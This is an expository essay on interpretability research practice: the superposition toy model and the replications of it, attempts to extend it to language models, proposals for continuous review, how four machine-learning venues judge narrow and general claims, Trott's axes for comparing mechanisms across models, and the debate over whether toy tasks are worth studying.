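Researchers also review one another's work outside conferences. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic, an AI developer, published the article on its own website with signed comments underneath. Other researchers re-ran the experiments and found a solution the original team had missed. They could not settle whether large language models store features in the same way, and later researchers have only partly tested this.

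### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with m dimensions can represent m features at right angles to one another, so that none interferes with the others. If features are rarely active together, the network can represent more of them by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It would explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

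To find out whether networks really do this, they built one whose features they knew in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original with the same weights:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of directions and measure how much one feature leaks into the reconstruction of another. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this leakage interference.

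Training minimises a weighted squared error:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. An error of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the loss on a feature of importance 1 and 0.009 on a feature of importance 0.1, so a network with too few dimensions for both has a lower loss if it leaves out the second.

A network without the ReLU represents the m most important features and ignores the rest, because superposition never lowers its loss. Adding the ReLU turns negative outputs into zero, so negative interference doesn't increase the loss when only one feature is active.

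A network can store two features in one dimension by giving them weights 1 and −1, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. The input (0.8, 0) becomes h = 0.8, and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. The input (0.8, 0.4) becomes h = 0.4, and the network returns (0.4, 0), getting both values wrong. The arrangement therefore works well only if the two features seldom occur together. In the experiments, networks trained on dense features represented only as many features as they had dimensions. As sparsity increased, they began to store extra features in superposition, starting with the less important ones.

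### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features were each active 5 per cent of the time, the best two-dimensional solution arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the network's five outputs are as follows.

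| Features active (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

*Math for AI safety* (2026) also calculates the excess in the second row, which is fairly mild. The third row is a real failure because the highest output belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. But at this sparsity two or more features are active in only about 2.3 per cent of inputs. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 81 per cent and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

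The network can also correct the first row. If it lengthens every direction until its squared length is 1.447 and sets every bias to −0.447, a feature active alone at value 1 produces exactly 1, and its neighbours produce exactly 0. The correction is imperfect, because the same feature at value 0.5 produces 0.28. The trained networks used an intermediate solution, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

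Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or about 2.5, so each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension and the five together fill two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions including 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

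The pentagon is easy to disturb. When the authors made one feature rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs. Training in two dimensions was unreliable, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The pentagon is therefore the best solution they found, and a typical seed may produce a different one.

### Signed comments and replications

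For "Toy Models of Superposition", the authors invited comments from outside researchers who had already discussed preliminary results with them. The paper's page now carries ten comments, six of which report replications. Several of these replications include the phase diagrams, which show the levels of sparsity and importance at which a network ignores a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it its own dimension.

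| Commenters | What they re-ran | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan (Redwood Research) | Basic results, phase diagrams, one geometry plot | Other activation functions give quite different phase diagrams |
| Tom McGrath (DeepMind) | Basic results, phase diagrams | An exact solution for two features in one dimension |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing (OpenAI) | Basic results, feature dimensionality, sudden jumps in training | Found the results easy to replicate |
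| Spencer Becker-Kahn (Future of Humanity Institute) | Key graphs of the basic results | Plots from very small models that fit the account of geometry and training |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Several results | Ways to train toy networks whose neurons each respond to one feature |
| Marius Hobbhahn (University of Tübingen) | Basic results, networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer | Most findings of a follow-up paper on memorisation |

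All six replications confirmed the results they tested. The replicators mentioned in the authors' note on code wrote their own programs from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code cannot explain the agreement. The draft also described the experiments well enough for outsiders to repeat them.

Sachan and McGrath tested the theory. Sachan's result limits the phase diagrams to networks whose activation function (the rule a unit applies to its input) is ReLU. McGrath questioned the list of solutions behind the theoretical diagram. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues had compared three solutions: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. McGrath solved this case exactly, without biases, and found a fourth solution in which both weights are about 0.71 and both outputs equal the average of the two inputs.

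On the input (0.8, 0.4), this fourth solution returns (0.6, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.32 for the antipodal pair. On (0.8, 0), it returns (0.4, 0.4), with an error of 0.32, while the pair makes no error. Averaging therefore does better when both features matter and often occur together. The authors replied that they had not realised this could be a solution without correlated features. McGrath also explained a blurry region in their diagram, where one solution changes into another smoothly instead of abruptly.

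In their acknowledgements, the authors credit both researchers' questions and extra work with clarifying their understanding of these phase changes, partly in the article itself. Such explicit credit is rare among the papers discussed so far.

The other comments extended the work. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained mathematically why the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions when directions are well spread out. Neel Nanda, who also led the work on modular addition, tested the article's assumption that networks represent features as directions. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer on the board game Othello and failed to read the colour of each square from it with a linear method. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested that the network might be using different features. Nanda found that it recorded whether a piece belonged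 to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear method could read this. The result is good evidence for the assumption, because Olah's prediction went against the evidence available at the time, but it does not show that the Othello network uses superposition.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder recovered the known features in a toy dataset almost exactly, but that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Their code was proprietary, so the forum post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the toy result and released new code. Sharkey wrote on a forum that readers' comments had made him a bit less confident in how he had generated the toy data.

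The comments on the page are less independent than a list of outside institutions suggests. The authors chose whom to invite, two of them wrote one of the comments, and Schiefer, also an author of the article, co-wrote another. No comment reports a failed replication, but researchers who tried and failed may not have been invited. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024) offers some reassurance because its author was not invited and set out to replicate every plot. The toy results seem solid, but repeating them on the same kind of synthetic data cannot show how language models store their features.

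### From the toy model to language models

Elhage and colleagues ranked their findings by how far they expected them to generalise. They thought that superposition was likely to occur in real networks, as was a mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They considered the geometry and the jumps during training "much more uncertain", and suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, also noted that the original study had covered only networks with unlimited data.

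Anthropic's later work on a large language model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), says of the toy networks only that superposition occurs "in at least some situations". *Representational Capacity* (2026) goes further. It argues that because researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, the features must be nearly at right angles. This doesn't follow, because having more features than dimensions means only that some must overlap, and they could overlap heavily. The count also comes from sparse autoencoders, and Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. They still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

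Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using the toy model to predict how a language model's loss depends on its width. When a network represents many more features than its m dimensions, the squared overlap between two feature directions is typically about 1/m. If those overlaps cause most of the error, the loss should also fall as 1/m. In their toy networks, when superposition was strong, the loss fell at this rate for a wide range of feature frequencies. When superposition was weak, the loss depended on how common the omitted features were.

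They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The directions came from the final weight matrix, which converts the model's activity into a score for every token. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, and the losses fitted the formula

L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on model size. The toy model predicts α = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore leave 53 per cent of the size-dependent loss, where the toy model predicts 50.

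This is impressive for a model that has no attention, is trained on synthetic data and uses a different loss function, and a better test than a general resemblance. But it concerns tokens at the output, while interpretability researchers mostly care about concepts in the middle of the network. The directions for 50,000 tokens cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so a model that represents every token has to let them overlap. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this measurement cannot show that training arranged them carefully.

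The loss is also ambiguous evidence, because wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues expect the loss due to limited depth to fall at a similar rate, but acknowledge they do not know its formula. They also do not explain why language models would have strong superposition. They produced it in their toy networks by adjusting weight decay, and for the strongest cases they replaced the decay with a term that pushed each direction towards length 1.

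In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the geometry on real text. They kept the equation of the 2022 network but replaced the independent synthetic features with a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Real words are correlated. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, leakage from one improves the reconstruction of the other, so placing them close together reduces the network's error.

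The trained networks grouped words by meaning and arranged the months in a circle. Other researchers had already seen both patterns in language models, but the original toy model had not explained them. The groups were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle with fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs with six to ten. The regular shapes reported in 2022 are therefore one of several possible outcomes, which depend on the data, the width and the training settings.

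Elhage and colleagues had anticipated some of this, reporting that their toy network tended to represent correlated features at right angles and, when it had too few dimensions, placed them close together. Prieto and colleagues extended this result to realistic correlations, but also used a toy network. The 2022 ranking has held up well so far, with more support for superposition than for pentagonal arrangements of features.

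### A proposal for continuous review

Much of this checking happened in comments, forum posts and follow-ups that no conference collects. Lan and colleagues argue that such material is valuable but hard to find. One of their examples is the causal scrubbing of the GPT-2 name circuit, which a researcher posted as a comment on a blog post. They propose a three-part system of continuous review to complement peer review.

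The first is a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others comment on them or continue the work. The platform would preserve findings like McGrath's exact solution, which he called a "minor additional result". It would also give contributors a public record of their reviews and partial contributions, which currently earn them little credit.

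The second part is a set of shared guidelines that users propose, debate with evidence and revise. Lan and colleagues offer tables of common pitfalls as a starting point.

| Pitfall | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fails on new inputs | Test it on altered and held-out data |
| Authors choose favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report failures |
| A method finds patterns in anything | Run it on random networks or scrambled labels |
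| The evidence is only a correlation | Ablate or patch the component |
| A patching result depends on the altered prompt | Repeat it with several sets of prompts |
| Backup components hide the effect of an ablation | Try several ablations |
| Sparse autoencoder features change with the seed | Compare several training runs |

The third part would record what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or assumption. If an assumption failed, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. For superposition, the claim that networks arrange features in regular shapes would be linked to the assumption that features are independent. The result from Wikipedia text would then cast doubt on that claim for language models, but not on the claim that a small network can store five features in two dimensions, a distinction that is lost when a citation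 points to the whole article.

Lan and colleagues admit that the platform needs active users and that they have not yet recruited any. Anthropic's article is an encouraging precedent but an unusually easy case, since it came from a prominent laboratory, used tiny networks and had invited commenters. An obscure paper on a large model might attract no replications, and readers could mistake that for approval. The proposal would be safer if the platform showed how many people had tried to reproduce each claim, including those who failed.

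Letting anyone comment would reduce the authors' control over who responds, but it would also bring in spam and uninformed opinion. The proposed remedy is to let readers filter for verified experts. In a small field, many of those experts will have worked with the authors or compete with them, so verified expertise does not establish independence. Commenters could state their ties to the authors, and someone other than the authors could choose a few paid replicators.

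Better organisation would not have settled every dispute either. The conflict over group multiplication, which opens the proposal, ended when a third team worked out new mathematics. A shared platform might have brought the conflicting evidence together sooner, but somebody would still have had to work out the mathematics. The proposal also concedes that exhaustive testing may cost too much for the largest models.

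A study can pass a checklist based on the guidelines and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn against this, but their own sample tool has the same weakness. It uses a language model to decide whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence on ten points. The sample explanation, of a circuit for indirect object identification, passes eight and fails on multiple seeds and on ties between components during pruning. Asking about seeds is useful, but the tool judges only the written explanation and does not repeat any experiments, so it could pass a confident description of a faulty ablation.

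Their worked example of an audit has a similar weakness. In an imagined study of a medical model, the auditors reject the central claim because the researchers measured the probability of the label "urgent" instead of the logit difference between "urgent" and its alternative. An auditor who had learned from this example to prefer logit differences would have approved the metric that the reviewer of the GPT-2 small circuit questioned. The proposal also includes a better rule, that the metric should match the hypothesis, but only someone who understands the study's claims can apply it.

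## Criteria for calling a mechanism general

The main machine learning venues tell reviewers how well the evidence must support a claim and how much credit a narrow finding deserves, but they don't define a general mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) addresses generality directly by distinguishing several ways mechanisms in different language models can correspond. Neither the reviewer instructions nor Trott's paper addresses some researchers' doubt that toy models are worth explaining at all.

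### Evidence and significance at four venues

ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions before recommending a decision: what problem the paper tackles, whether its approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. A study of a toy model can support its claims very well and still struggle to show significance. ICLR wants papers to contribute new and relevant knowledge that matters to its community, but it does not require state-of-the-art results.

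ICML separates the two judgements more explicitly, telling reviewers that soundness is distinct from impact. A rigorous paper with a modest contribution can score highly for soundness, and a paper with an exciting idea has to meet the same standard. The overall recommendation combines the two. A paper scoring 5 (accept) should have high impact on one branch of AI, or at least moderate impact on several. A score of 4 (weak accept) is for a paper that others are likely to build on but that has weaknesses such as limited evaluation.

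NeurIPS uses a similar scale. In 2026 it also had authors choose one of five contribution types, which they could not change after submission. It expects most papers to fall under "General", where reviewers ask whether the claims are well supported and whether others are likely to use the ideas. Two of the other types are relevant to claims of generality.

The NeurIPS "Concept & Feasibility" option is for highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. It still requires strong support for the claims, as well as high significance and originality. Someone who has found an algorithm in a few small networks and suspects that many others use it might want to choose this option, but they would need more than a guess based on one network.

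"Negative Results" suits a paper showing that a well-known mechanism does not carry over to other networks. The result has to be surprising, and the paper has to analyse the failure, not just report it. Zhong and colleagues' study of modular addition would meet this standard fairly well, because they worked out what the Pizza networks did in place of the Clock. Reporting only that the Clock was absent probably would not have been enough.

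*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the most accommodating rules for narrow results. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, decisions depend on whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The journal deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, papers that meet both criteria should be accepted even if their contribution is modest, but papers that make bold claims without evidence should not. Editors can recognise importance separately by awarding certifications to accepted papers.

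TMLR also lets authors close a gap between claim and evidence by either running more experiments or reducing the claim.

### A bracket-counting paper under each set of rules

The venues also differ in how they handle requests for new experiments. NeurIPS asks reviewers to explain what question a proposed experiment would answer, and to remember that authors may not have the computing power to run it quickly. Before the authors reply, the area chair writes an initial meta-review listing the issues that could change the decision. This list should steer authors away from unreasonable requests, and the area chair should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all the questions well. TMLR asks reviewers to mark whether each requested change is critical for acceptance or would only strengthen the work. ICML's main review form has no separate rule about experiments, but reviewers should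 ask only questions whose answers would probably change their evaluation, clear up a confusion or address a critical limitation.

Suppose the researcher with the bracket-counting network trains twenty copies from new seeds. Seventeen use a single counting unit, and three spread the count over several units. She claims that one-layer networks trained on this task usually count brackets with one unit, and describes the three exceptions. A reviewer accepts the evidence but asks her to find the same mechanism in a language model. The instructions suggest the outcomes below, though real reviewers may not follow the instructions.

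| Venue | How the narrow claim might fare | How she could answer the request |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Reviewers accept the evidence but may doubt that it contributes enough | The experiment would change the paper's content, which goes beyond what reviewers should ask |
| NeurIPS | A good mark for quality, with significance depending on whether others would build on the result | The experiment would not test her claim, and the area chair can leave it off the list of key issues |
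| ICML | A high mark for soundness, but an overall score that could fall on either side of acceptance | The result would not change how well the evidence supports her claim |
| TMLR | Probable acceptance if some researchers could learn from it | The change would strengthen the paper but is not critical |

If she had written "neural networks count brackets" instead, she would have a problem with evidence at all four venues. At TMLR or ICLR, she could upload a version with a narrower claim during the discussion. At NeurIPS, she could only promise to narrow the claim, because reviewers judge the original submission. After acceptance, NeurIPS lets authors edit the title and abstract, provided the new wording doesn't differ substantially from the old.

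Under the conferences' rules, an author who narrows her claim should get a higher mark for soundness but may get a lower one for significance, so she has some reason to keep a broad sentence in the abstract and hope that nobody objects. TMLR largely removes this incentive, since she needs only to interest some of its readers. But readers can learn little from acceptance there about how far a mechanism extends, beyond the fact that the evidence covers whatever range the authors stated.

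TMLR also suits replications. It says it might reject a class report that re-runs a published paper's experiments, because the report offers no wider lesson. It could accept a systematic study of whether a published method is robust or generalises, and award it a Reproducibility Certification. Repeating the 2023 modular addition experiment with several hundred seeds would fit, particularly if the researchers examined the networks that failed. Under the conferences' rules, the same study would have to compete on significance with papers that propose something new.

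None of these instructions helps a reviewer decide whether two networks have the same mechanism. ICML accepted two conflicting accounts of how networks perform group multiplication in consecutive years, and a reviewer could reasonably have judged that each paper's experiments supported its claims. To notice the conflict, reviewers would have needed a more precise idea of what the explanations had to agree on.

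### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott starts from the problem of sampling. Psychologists test some people to learn about people in general, and they have methods for deciding whether a sample represents the population. Interpretability researchers also generalise from a few cases, but they have not agreed on how to describe the population. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A researcher who finds a circuit in one instance has to explain which other instances should have it, and why.

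Whether a mechanism generalises depends on what counts as the same mechanism in another network. Researchers often report a circuit as a list of attention heads, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 to do the same job in another network, even one with the same design and training data. Trott proposes five other ways components could correspond across networks, which he calls axes.

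| Axis | What the networks share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Every network has a head that attends to the preceding token |
| Positional | The depth at which those components appear | The head is about halfway through the network |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which they appear | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | The head supplies information to an induction head in a later layer |
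| Configurational | A geometric arrangement of weights or activity | The heads occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott requires two components to match at least on the functional axis. If they do different jobs, they are not the same mechanism, however similar their positions. Matches on the other axes are optional, but he argues that they make the case more convincing and that differences can also be informative. For example, if a head appears earlier in training in large networks than in small ones, size probably affects how easily a network learns it.

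Induction heads are consistent across models on four of the five axes. Researchers have found that they appear in models of many sizes, sit at similar relative depths and develop in similar ways during training. They also work with previous-token heads by definition. Trott uses their success to derive two criteria for choosing other mechanisms that are likely to be robust.

A promising mechanism should be closely tied to the units the model processes and the task it trains on. An induction head looks up what followed an earlier copy of the current token, which is an obvious way for a language model to predict the next one. A function defined by an abstract human concept has no such link. The mechanism should also be able to form part of a more abstract computation. Some induction heads also respond to similar tokens, which might help a model learn from examples in its prompt, though researchers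 disagree about how much these heads contribute.

GPT-2's name circuit fits the first criterion because the part that proved more general copies an item from a list, which is closer to a language model's task than identifying an indirect object. But Trott derived the criteria from a mechanism already known to be widespread, so that mechanism can't also be used to test them. A fair test would include mechanisms that fail the criteria and check whether they vary more between models than mechanisms that meet them.

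### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tried out two of the axes on what he calls a 1-back head, a simple component that attends to the immediately preceding token. He reasoned that if researchers could not find regularities here, they would have little hope of finding them in complicated circuits.

He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine seeds of each, for a total of 36 models. He examined every model at 16 points in training while it read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

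R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i−1), for i from 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token when processing token i. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. In a four-token sentence, a head that gives shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to the preceding token has a score of 2.1 / 3, or 0.7.

Trott tracked the score of the highest-scoring head in each model through training. In all four sizes, the score began to rise sharply after roughly 1,000 steps, when the models had been trained on about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all the models. The average correlation between two models' score histories was 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they were not.

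Size still made a difference. Larger models tended to develop the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. The histories of two models also matched more closely when both were large.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest ones tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The four sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers generally attended less to preceding tokens, but the exact position varied considerably. Trott concluded that the timing of these heads' appearance is systematic but their position is not.

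This conclusion is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence of regular timing than they seem. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once and then level off will be highly correlated, even if they rise at somewhat different times. *Towards Universality* estimated what its matching procedure would find by chance, and a similar baseline would help here. Pythia also has no saved versions between steps 512 and 1,000, a crucial period, so two heads that formed at steps 520 and 990 would look nearly simultaneous.

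The models also share the same training data and train on the same number of tokens at each step, so this study can't show whether the number of steps or the number of tokens matters. A family with a different training schedule might develop the heads at another point. The higher peaks in large models may partly reflect how Trott measured them. A large model has more heads, so its best head will tend to score higher even by chance.

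Trott repeated the analysis with another measure, the ratio between a head's attention to the previous token and its attention to the current one. The timing results were qualitatively the same, but the position results were not, so the finding about position depends partly on the metric.

More importantly, the study does not test the functional axis, which Trott considers essential. A head can attend to the preceding token without passing on anything the model uses. Ablating the heads, or patching their output, would show whether they affect predictions. Trott acknowledges the omission and calls the components "putative" 1-back heads.

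### Applying the axes to other networks

The developmental axis would have been less useful for modular addition. The models that Nanda and colleagues trained from five seeds learned the rule at different times, but all used the same family of waves. Timing is not always the most regular feature of a mechanism, so researchers have to find out which axes matter for each one.

Mamba and the transformer show why it helps to assess each axis separately. Both perform induction, so they match on the functional axis, but they differ in position and in the components involved. Arora and colleagues at first mistook the difference in position for a difference in function. A table with a separate entry for each axis might have led them to ask which entry their experiment had measured, though it would not have given them the right answer.

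The functional axis is ambiguous because researchers can describe a function at different levels. The Clock and Pizza networks both add numbers modulo 59, so they have the same function on a loose definition, but they differ if the function is defined as "multiply the coordinates of two points". Trott's framework leaves the choice of level to the researcher.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a stricter standard. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activity it predicts at each layer i, s_i, closely matches the network's actual activity, x_i, over a stated distribution of inputs.

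This definition would have exposed the weak point in the matrix account of group multiplication, which left the neurons' computation largely unexplained. Under the definition, an explanation can be faithful on one set of inputs and fail on another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote the definition for a single model. One could extend it by calling a mechanism general over a set of networks if the same explanation is faithful to each of them. Mamba is again a problem, because one explanation can't match both a two-layer and a one-layer version of induction layer by layer. The researcher would first have to state which steps belong to which layers in each network. If she can choose that mapping after seeing the results, she can make very different networks appear to agree. Fixing the mapping in advance, or testing it on seeds she had not used to choose it, would limit this risk.

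### Which networks to sample, and who runs them

Even with a precise definition of agreement, researchers still have to choose which networks to compare. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in their survey of open problems that interpretability research has covered a narrow range of model families. Trott similarly complains that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups build them for their own purposes. Few developers release several seeds or the intermediate stages of training. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly available family, but agreement within one family may come from choices its developers made for all its members.

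Trott considers the objection that automation will make this problem less important. If software can find the circuits in any new model, researchers can examine each model directly and have less need to extrapolate. He replies that they would still need a way to describe how the circuits differ, and that predicting those differences would be a sign of progress. An automated search with one fixed method could also find the same artefact in every model, because a circuit's apparent quality depends on the method used to test it, as the ablation tests on GPT-2's name circuit showed.

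AI agents that write and run code might also make extra experiments easier to run, but NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share a submission or its code with any language model that the conference has not approved. A reviewer therefore can't ask an agent of their choice to rerun a paper's experiments with ten more random seeds. In 2026 NeurIPS planned to provide a language model for reviewers to use on some of the papers they review, as part of an experiment on reviewing.

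NeurIPS gives authors more freedom to use agents, but they must describe an agent's role if it is an important or unusual part of the method, and they remain responsible for the results. An agent could save them much of the work of adapting an analysis to another architecture, but it would not reduce the compute needed to train the networks. Toy models take little compute to train, so reviewers could reasonably ask for more replications in work on toy models than in work on large language models.

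### Whether toy tasks are worth explaining

Better criteria for generality matter less if the original mechanisms are not worth generalising. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and methods that don't scale had helped make mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. He had set two toy challenges himself, but wrote that future challenges and benchmarks should not be toy problems.

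Defenders of toy tasks replied that more people can afford to work on them, and that researchers can test and improve ideas quickly. A toy task can also isolate one part of a difficult problem. New methods often perform badly at first, so requiring them to work immediately on a large model might eliminate some that would have worked after refinement. Researchers can later discard the methods that don't scale. Some also pointed to other sciences, where simple cases have led to theories that solved practical problems.

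Casper found it plausible that insights from small networks could prove useful in unexpected ways, but he thought the argument vague, and it was not obvious to him that they would be particularly useful for AI safety. He also argued that toy problems are a different and easier kind of problem. By analogy, he said that people who wrote simple programs for search or modular addition by hand, and then studied them, would not be making much progress on program synthesis, which aims to make computers write programs. He wrote that work on toy problems should at some point produce tools that compete with other engineering methods, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

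Some later evidence partly answers this objection. For example, the superposition model roughly predicts language models' losses, and the one-token delay appears in both small and pretrained Mamba networks. Researchers can therefore learn something about larger models from toy ones, but these results are explanations, and Casper was asking for useful tools.

Nanda has a different reason for scepticism, although his modular addition paper is one of the best-known examples of this kind of work. He thinks its main achievement was to show that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network in detail. A field needs such a demonstration, but each further one adds less, and he thinks work on algorithmic tasks is largely exhausted. His techniques relied heavily on the Fourier structure of modular addition and are not much use on real models. He also warns that people underestimate how much harder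 it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He prefers to study language models, including small ones, because they are better stand-ins for the systems he wants to understand.

He allows an exception for a toy task that captures some property of real models that researchers care about. Associative recall arguably qualifies, since language models often have to retrieve information from earlier in a text. Superposition does too, if language models store features this way. Combining permutations of five objects is harder to defend on these grounds.

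Such tasks can also be useful without resembling anything a language model does, because they let researchers test their methods on networks where they can check the answer. Known answers helped Miller and colleagues show that a circuit depends on the ablation method, and helped a third team resolve the conflict over permutation networks. If a standard of evidence fails in these conditions, researchers should not rely on it for a model with billions of parameters. Success is less informative, because a method that works on a clean synthetic task may still fail on ordinary text.

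One researcher who studies small networks has complained that people keep asking whether his results will apply to large language models. He compares his networks to laboratory mice. Judah Folkman, a cancer researcher whose drugs had cured tumours in mice, reportedly told a journalist that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably cure you. On this view, a scientist can make an important discovery in a simple system and state exactly how far it extends, but machine learning reviewers would treat that modesty as a weakness.

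The written instructions don't support such a strict attitude, since none of the four venues requires evidence from a language model. ICLR and ICML have also accepted several of the toy studies, including the one on modular addition. But some reviewers may still behave as the complaint describes, and accepted papers can't show how many similar ones reviewers rejected. The comparison with mice also gives a reason for caution, because many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Medical researchers know this because they run human trials and count the failures. Interpretability researchers could similarly predict which toy mechanisms will appear in a particular language model before they examine it, then publish both the correct and incorrect predictions.
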